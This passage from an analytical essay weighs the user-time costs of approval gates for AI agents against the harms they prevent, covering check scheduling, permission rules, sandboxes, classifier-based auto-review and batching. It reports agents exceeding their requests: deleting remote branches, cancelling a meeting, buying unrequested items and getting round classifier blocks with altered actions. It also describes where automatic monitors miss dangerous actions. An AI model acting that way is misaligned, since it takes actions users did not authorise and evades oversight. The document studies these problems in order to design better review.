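The research company Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in 2015 that false declines affected $118 billion of American card purchases a year, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. The $118 billion is the value of the purchases, not the profit lost, and many of those customers will have paid another way. Even so, the estimate gave banks and merchants a reason to look at false declines as well as missed fraud.

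Alves and colleagues include a similar loss in their test on bank account applications, where they give wrongly rejecting an honest applicant 0.057 times the weight of missing a fraud. With that weight, a bank should reject an application if the chance of fraud is above 5.4%. They also tried a fifth of that weight and five times it, which would move the cutoff to 1.1% and 22%. But they derived the 0.057 from a target of wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants, not from what a rejected applicant loses.

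Like false declines, approval gates harm users when the decision is wrong, but they also do so when the right decision comes late. Card payments mostly avoid this delay because software decides within milliseconds. The law requires federal agencies to count what users lose, and merchants have a reason to count it because they lose sales when they refuse good customers. A compliance team that makes another department wait may have neither reason.

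### How far "routinely" is true

Most of the models count the user's attention in some form, so the claim that threshold methods routinely leave out friction is too broad. Several recent models also include delay, and several don't. The claim is more accurate for interruption, which most recent models ignore or fold into a flat penalty, and most accurate for abandonment. Only Wang and Rachev include anything like abandonment, and they count it as part of the penalty for delay.

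Two literature reviews support the general point. Alves and colleagues knew of only one earlier learning-to-defer method for several experts that controlled how many cases went to people, and it did so by assigning each expert a fixed cost. Wang and Rachev found that most existing models assume a constant cost. Both papers introduce a method to fill the gap they describe, so their authors had some reason to emphasize that gap.

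These models and documents are not a random sample, and they don't cover what companies do in private. A payment company could test new thresholds every week, measure how many customers leave, and publish nothing. OpenTable's adjustable thresholds and Anthropic's new default show that some companies respond to staff shortages or friction. It is unknown whether they also quantify the user's wait.

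### The case for leaving friction out

One defense of leaving out the user's time is that a few seconds hardly matter next to such large harms. Wang and Rachev note that in fields such as fraud and healthcare, missing a problem can do orders of magnitude more harm than a delay. The customer-database example supports this argument, because counting friction didn't change the decision.

Comparing one disaster with one short wait ignores how many waits it takes to prevent a disaster. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, a gate has to stop about 7,400 commands to prevent one harmful action. That costs about $1,500 at 20 cents per request, which counts only the user's attention, and about $15,800 at $2.15, which includes the other losses. A gate against a $10,000 loss is therefore worth having only if those other losses are left out.

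Another defense is that the burden of waits and interruptions is too hard to measure. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on alerts, describes a study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work, while others found them very disruptive. Estimating how disruptive an interruption would be at a given moment can also be intrusive. The system that Horvitz and colleagues proposed would have drawn on the user's calendar, typing and the sounds in their office.

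Users can put a price on interruptions themselves. *Coordinates* (2002) describes a system that predicted when people would be available and let them set a dollar cost for interruptions at different levels of busyness. The system then weighted each cost by how likely it was to apply. For example, if there is an 80% chance that someone is in a meeting where an interruption costs $10, and an interruption otherwise costs $1, the expected cost is $8.20.

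A rough estimate of the cost of asking is often enough. Asking was worth 40 cents for the settings file and $25 for the customer database, so at any cost between those two figures, the agent should ask about the database but not the settings file. A method that leaves the cost out is treating it as zero.

Like the user's time, harm is hard to quantify, but nobody leaves it out for that reason. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the 125 test actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real people also disagree about risk, and anyone setting a threshold still has to choose some figure.

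A more serious worry is that counting the user's time will lead to too little review. A manager can measure waiting every day but can only guess at the harm that review prevents, because a prevented disaster leaves no record. The manager may therefore give waiting too much weight. The company may also gain from faster work while someone else bears the harm. In Wang and Rachev's model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the queue grows, and a company could use that result to justify employing too few reviewers.

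A company can guard against this by fixing some limits first. Wang and Rachev also consider a maximum risk above which the software may never decide alone, however long the queue gets. Friction then affects only the cases below that maximum. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid an agent to act alone in particular situations, regardless of what it calculated.

Requiring review for every case above a maximum risk doesn't eliminate delay. Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour, 30 of them are above the maximum, and two reviewers can each handle 12 an hour. The backlog grows by six cases an hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour day. The company then has to hire more reviewers, take on less work, or let some of those cases through without review. If it never measured the wait, it may end up skipping reviews without having decided to.

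### What happens to friction that nobody counts

A method that leaves out some of the user's losses can provide less safety than intended. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then gets worse with each further one until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. When that number was 25, sending every action for review let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending 64%, the best share, let 42% through. When it was 50, sending every action let 39% through, and sending the best share, 72%, let 22% through.

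Turan's simulation assumes fatigue, so it can't show that fatigue happens, and Turan had to guess how fast reviewers tire. But the direction of the effect agrees with Anthropic's test, in which people refused the dangerous command less often late in a session. Turan's model also leaves out users who switch to bypass mode, which reduces protection further.

This answers much of the worry about too little review, because setting a gate without accounting for friction can also lead to it. A capacity limit like the one in DeCCaF would prevent some of the damage without assigning a value to anyone's time, provided the company bases it on how many reviews people can do before their attention starts to fail, rather than how many fit in a working day.

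The argument works less well for people who wait for someone else's approval. When a compliance team holds up an employee's payment, the employee can't approve it unread or turn off the approval step. The employee's lost time doesn't weaken the review, so a company that counts friction only when it reduces safety would have no reason to count that time.

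## Gate designs that reduce waiting and rework

A company can reduce the time users lose to approval gates without giving up review. It can move checks to better moments, send fewer actions to a person, or let the agent keep working while a request is pending.

### Checks that prevent rework

Checking every step of a long task takes a lot of attention, but if the user checks only the final result, one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the best schedule between these extremes.

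The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something was wrong, people usually went through the same cycle of checking whether the result looked right, going through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, correcting the agent, and waiting while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards.

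Zhou and colleagues' model calculates how long this cycle takes for any choice of checks. If the user has confirmed the first *i* steps and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *f*(*m*) × [*d* × (*m* − *i*) + *e* + *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time to confirm the result, *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and *f*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the user spends *d* on each step since the last check to find it, then *e* explaining the correction. The agent spends *r* redoing each step from *m* to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the first *j* steps are right, and it is zero after the last step. A program can therefore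 work backwards from the end and choose the best next check for each starting point. This version uses the same times for every step, though the full model lets them vary.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. An agent starting at step 1 should stop for a check after step 2. One starting at step 2 should stop after step 3, and one starting at step 3 should run to the end. So if the first two steps are right, the user checks only twice, after steps 2 and 5. The check after step 3 is needed only if step 2 was wrong and has to be redone. Excluding time that is the same under every schedule, this schedule takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

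Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people, using a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, tasks with scheduled checks took 4.5% longer. Users spent more time confirming results in total, but each check was 38% quicker because it covered only the latest steps. The agent also spent 22% less time redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

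These averages come from trials that all contained a mistake, which favors the extra checks. Suppose the checks save 36 seconds when there is a mistake and add 12 seconds when there isn't, about what they added when the mistake came late. They save time overall only if more than a quarter of tasks contain a mistake. The study's schedules use an assumed accuracy of 87.5–93% per step, based on agents from 2025. At those rates, about two in three tasks contain a mistake.

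More accurate agents need fewer checks, because a check takes about the same time whether or not there is a mistake to find. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an agent edits an image in 16 steps. Confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing a step takes ten. If 91% of steps are right, there is a 53% chance of a mistake in the first eight. A check halfway through saves about 48 seconds on average, mostly because the agent doesn't have to redo the second half. If 99% of steps are right, the chance of an early mistake is 8% and the average saving is about eight seconds, less than the check takes. The full model shows the same pattern, with a check after nearly every step at 70% accuracy or below but only one at the end at 99%.

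The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement. In further simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checking at random points, as long as the average number of random checks was right. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a rough estimate of the agent's accuracy.

The experiment leaves out the time lost when a check interrupts other work, because participants had nothing else to do. By the earlier estimate, an interruption takes 57 seconds of a busy user's time beyond the time spent deciding, so a single extra check would take longer than the 36 seconds saved. Developers could include this in the model by making *C* larger, which would spread the checks further apart. The model also includes only time, so it might schedule the next check just after the agent has deleted something important. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future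 work add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

Many developers seem to want checks of this kind even when nothing dangerous is imminent. *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a survey in which 11 of 21 respondents preferred check-ins at key milestones, while only two wanted the agent to stop just for risky actions.

### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule saves the user from answering the same question again. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven of them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

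One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model let routine actions run and sent the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules at the start, covering spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
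| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Users' own rules cut the number of prompts by 39% but the total time by only 9%. The time difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Writing the rules used up part of the time saved. Each user in this group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, so writing the rules must have taken about 31 seconds. If users kept the same rules for a second day and behaved the same way, they would save about 44 seconds that day compared with approving everything.

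Automatic review cut the number of prompts by 44% but the time users spent on them by only 16%. The remaining prompts took 12 seconds each, compared with 8 when users handled every approval themselves, presumably because the model had removed the easy ones. A company that counts only prompts will overestimate how much time it has saved.

Users who wrote their own rules also blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Of the 148 that ran, the rules allowed only 15, and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. These users approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The study can't show why, but people who had just written rules may have felt they had already been careful.

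Users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which suggests that many people want the agent to consult them. For private data, 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask", even though a "never" rule would have blocked only unrequested actions. But users didn't know what the agent would do when they chose their rules. The categories were also so broad that a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass.

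Narrower rules might let users settle more decisions in advance. For example, the agent could message people the user has approved several times, but ask before messaging anyone new. For coding agents, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends rules that allow a specific command, such as running a project's tests, over rules that allow any Python program.

The study covered only one simulated day, with no real consequences. Its sample is also slightly uneven because the researcher later recruited extra people for the group with its own rules. Among the original participants, that group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was still 25 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action.

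### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary by limiting what the agent can damage. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40% less often with a sandbox than without one. That would save about 22 minutes a day for a developer who would otherwise answer 50 requests at 65 seconds each. Betts and colleagues don't describe a randomized comparison, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people do with the sandbox on.

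Agents still have to request approval to go outside the sandbox, most often for internet access. Blocked commands can also waste time. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying the same blocked command without asking for more access, which delayed the task even though the user saw no prompt. They recovered much better once the error message named the restriction that had stopped them.

Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring, so someone also has to maintain the sandbox boundary. If too many harmless actions reach that boundary, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of having a reviewer approve them repeatedly.

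### How automatic review routes an action

Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions automatically, but it first applies any rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval, according to Anthropic. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

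The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

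When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops altogether if it has no user interface.

A very long session could reach the limit of 20 blocks even if the agent does nothing wrong. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, about 5,000 of them would produce 20 blocks. Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, so older refusals stop counting.

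Cursor runs known-safe actions immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and uses a classifier to review the rest, according to its *Run Modes*. Gomes and McPeak add in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier can open files before deciding, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what the script contains.

The table shows what each company reports.

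| Product | Actions blocked | How often the user must step in | Dangerous actions missed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | Not reported as a share | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex | 1% of reviewed actions | 3 in 10,000 actions | 10% of synthetic cases |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions | At least once in 7% of chats | Not reported |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts only harmless actions, while the other two count every action their classifiers review. A company can also lower the share of blocked actions by sending more harmless ones to the classifier. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

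### What automatic review saves and adds

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review. At 65 seconds each, the 720 manual approval prompts in their snapshot would take 13 hours of a busy user's time, while the three stops that remain with automatic review would take about three minutes.

Waiting also falls, even though users who are rarely needed are less likely to be there when a request arrives. If users are away for 10% of the 720 prompts and the agent waits 40 minutes each time, the agents wait 48 hours in total. With only the three remaining stops, they wait two hours even if users are away for all of them.

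Automatic review adds a delay before each reviewed action, and sometimes blocks an action that the user would have wanted. Anthropic says a wrong block usually costs a single retry. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrong block at a rate of 0.4% is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If a retry takes 30 seconds, wrong blocks add an average of 24 seconds per session, which is less time than a busy user loses to one prompt. Users lose more time when the agent has no other way to do the task, because they then have to notice the problem and step in. In Codex, the user can approve a refused action for a single retry, though the reviewer may refuse it again. An agent may also get around a block by doing something slightly different from what the user wanted, and nobody would record that as a loss.

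OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That is probably an upper limit on its wrongful refusals in that sample, since users approve some requests without reading them.

The more serious problem is that the reviewer lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and could be worse for someone who checks every command. Few of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done so.

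Some users combine automatic and manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. A manager at the health company Garner has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These users keep manual approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so the examples don't show how common this practice is.

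Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under its previous default. For a user with three agents that each stopped every four minutes, that would cut requests from as many as 45 an hour to five. The Nuro engineer often runs three or four sessions at once, which would be hard with the old number of prompts.

It's less clear how much more work gets done, since the 25% increase in pull requests that Anthropic reports comes from a comparison of adopters, not an experiment. If those who chose auto mode were already submitting 15% more than their colleagues, the remaining increase would be only about 9%. A company could measure the effect by giving auto mode to a random half of its developers and comparing how many of each half's changes are still in use a month later.

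Users may also object to losing approval prompts they wanted. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that approving one command had switched them to automatic review because a box in the prompt was already ticked. The reply confirmed this and acknowledged that the design wasn't clear enough about consent.

### Approving a plan

Plan approval moves the user's main decision to the start of the task, which mainly reduces rework. Zhou and colleagues found that checks saved the most time when the mistake came early, which may explain this benefit. They also point out that early errors often come from a misunderstanding about the goal, which the user can correct before the agent builds on it.

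If a plan takes three minutes to read and a bad one would waste 40 minutes, reading is worthwhile when it prevents a wasted run at least 7.5% of the time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so reading them is worthwhile if at least one in five rejections prevents such a run.

With plan approval, the agent still has to wait for a response. Plans in the University of Washington traces took 21 minutes on average to get an answer, even though a user who has just given instructions may still be there. That delay probably matters less for an agent that will work for several hours than for one with a two-minute job.

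A plan also can't settle every later decision, because it may be vague about the actions that matter most. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent deleted branches from a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A plan to "remove old branches" would have been just as ambiguous, but one that listed the branches and where they were stored would have exposed the ambiguity.

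Specific plans could also help automatic review. When Anthropic's classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A plan that names each irreversible step gives the classifier clearer evidence of what the user agreed to.

### Answering requests in batches

Batching means holding requests and showing them to the user together. A batch of *n* requests interrupts the user once instead of *n* times, but the first request waits until the last one arrives, and the average wait is half the time it takes to collect the batch.

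Suppose a group of agents sends one person 12 requests an hour at even intervals. Each interruption costs $1.50, and each hour a task waits costs $6, as in the settings-file example. The table leaves out the time spent reading requests, which is the same in every row.

| Requests per batch | Interruption cost per hour | Delay cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.00 | $0 | $18.00 |
| 2 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
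| 3 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| 5 | $3.60 | $12.00 | $15.60 |
| 10 | $1.80 | $27.00 | $28.80 |

Small batches cut the cost by a third, but batches of ten are worse than no batching. In general, the best size is close to

√(2 × *λ* × *I* / *D*),

where *λ* (lambda) is the number of requests per hour, *I* is the cost of one interruption and *D* is the hourly delay cost of a waiting task. Here that gives 2.4. If delay cost only 50 cents an hour, the best size would be about eight or nine.

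Batching also affects how well people check requests. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants found longer histories harder to search for mistakes. A batch of unrelated requests could be even harder to check, because the user has to recall a different task for each one, and a single "approve all" button would make it easy to skip checking. Related requests, such as five downloads for the same project, are better candidates for batching. The best time to show them is between tasks, when an interruption does the least harm.

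### Working while a request is pending

An agent can batch approval requests within a task only if it keeps working after the first one. To do this safely, the software must track which parts of the task depend on the answer. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework in which a language model divides a task into a graph of smaller tasks and their dependencies. A conventional program then runs the smaller tasks in order, and the framework requires permission before high-risk operations. With a graph like this, an agent waiting for permission to send one report could still prepare the next.

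Letting the agent do independent work while it waits reduces delay but not attention time or interruption, and it saves nothing once that work runs out. The agent could then continue on a separate copy of the project, assuming the user will say yes. If users refuse 3% of routine permission requests and the agent works for 20 minutes while it waits, it wastes an average of 36 seconds of work per request. For a plan, with a 39% chance of rejection, the average waste is almost eight minutes. Guessing the answer therefore makes much more sense for routine permissions than for plans, provided the agent can do the later work without first taking the action it is asking about.

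Where the request appears also matters. Before auto mode, the Nuro engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to the workplace chat service Slack. A chat message can reach someone who has left their desk, but it may also draw them into other messages, as happened in the Microsoft logs.

For reversible actions, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown. The action goes ahead when the time runs out unless the user cancels it, and the user may be able to undo it afterwards. In the earlier example of a user who is away for 10% of requests, a 30-second countdown would cut the mean wait from 247 seconds to

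0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 10 seconds.

But in one case in ten, the action would run without anyone seeing the request. That may be fine for moving a file to another folder, but not for anything that affects other people, such as canceling a weekly meeting, as one of the Friday agents did.
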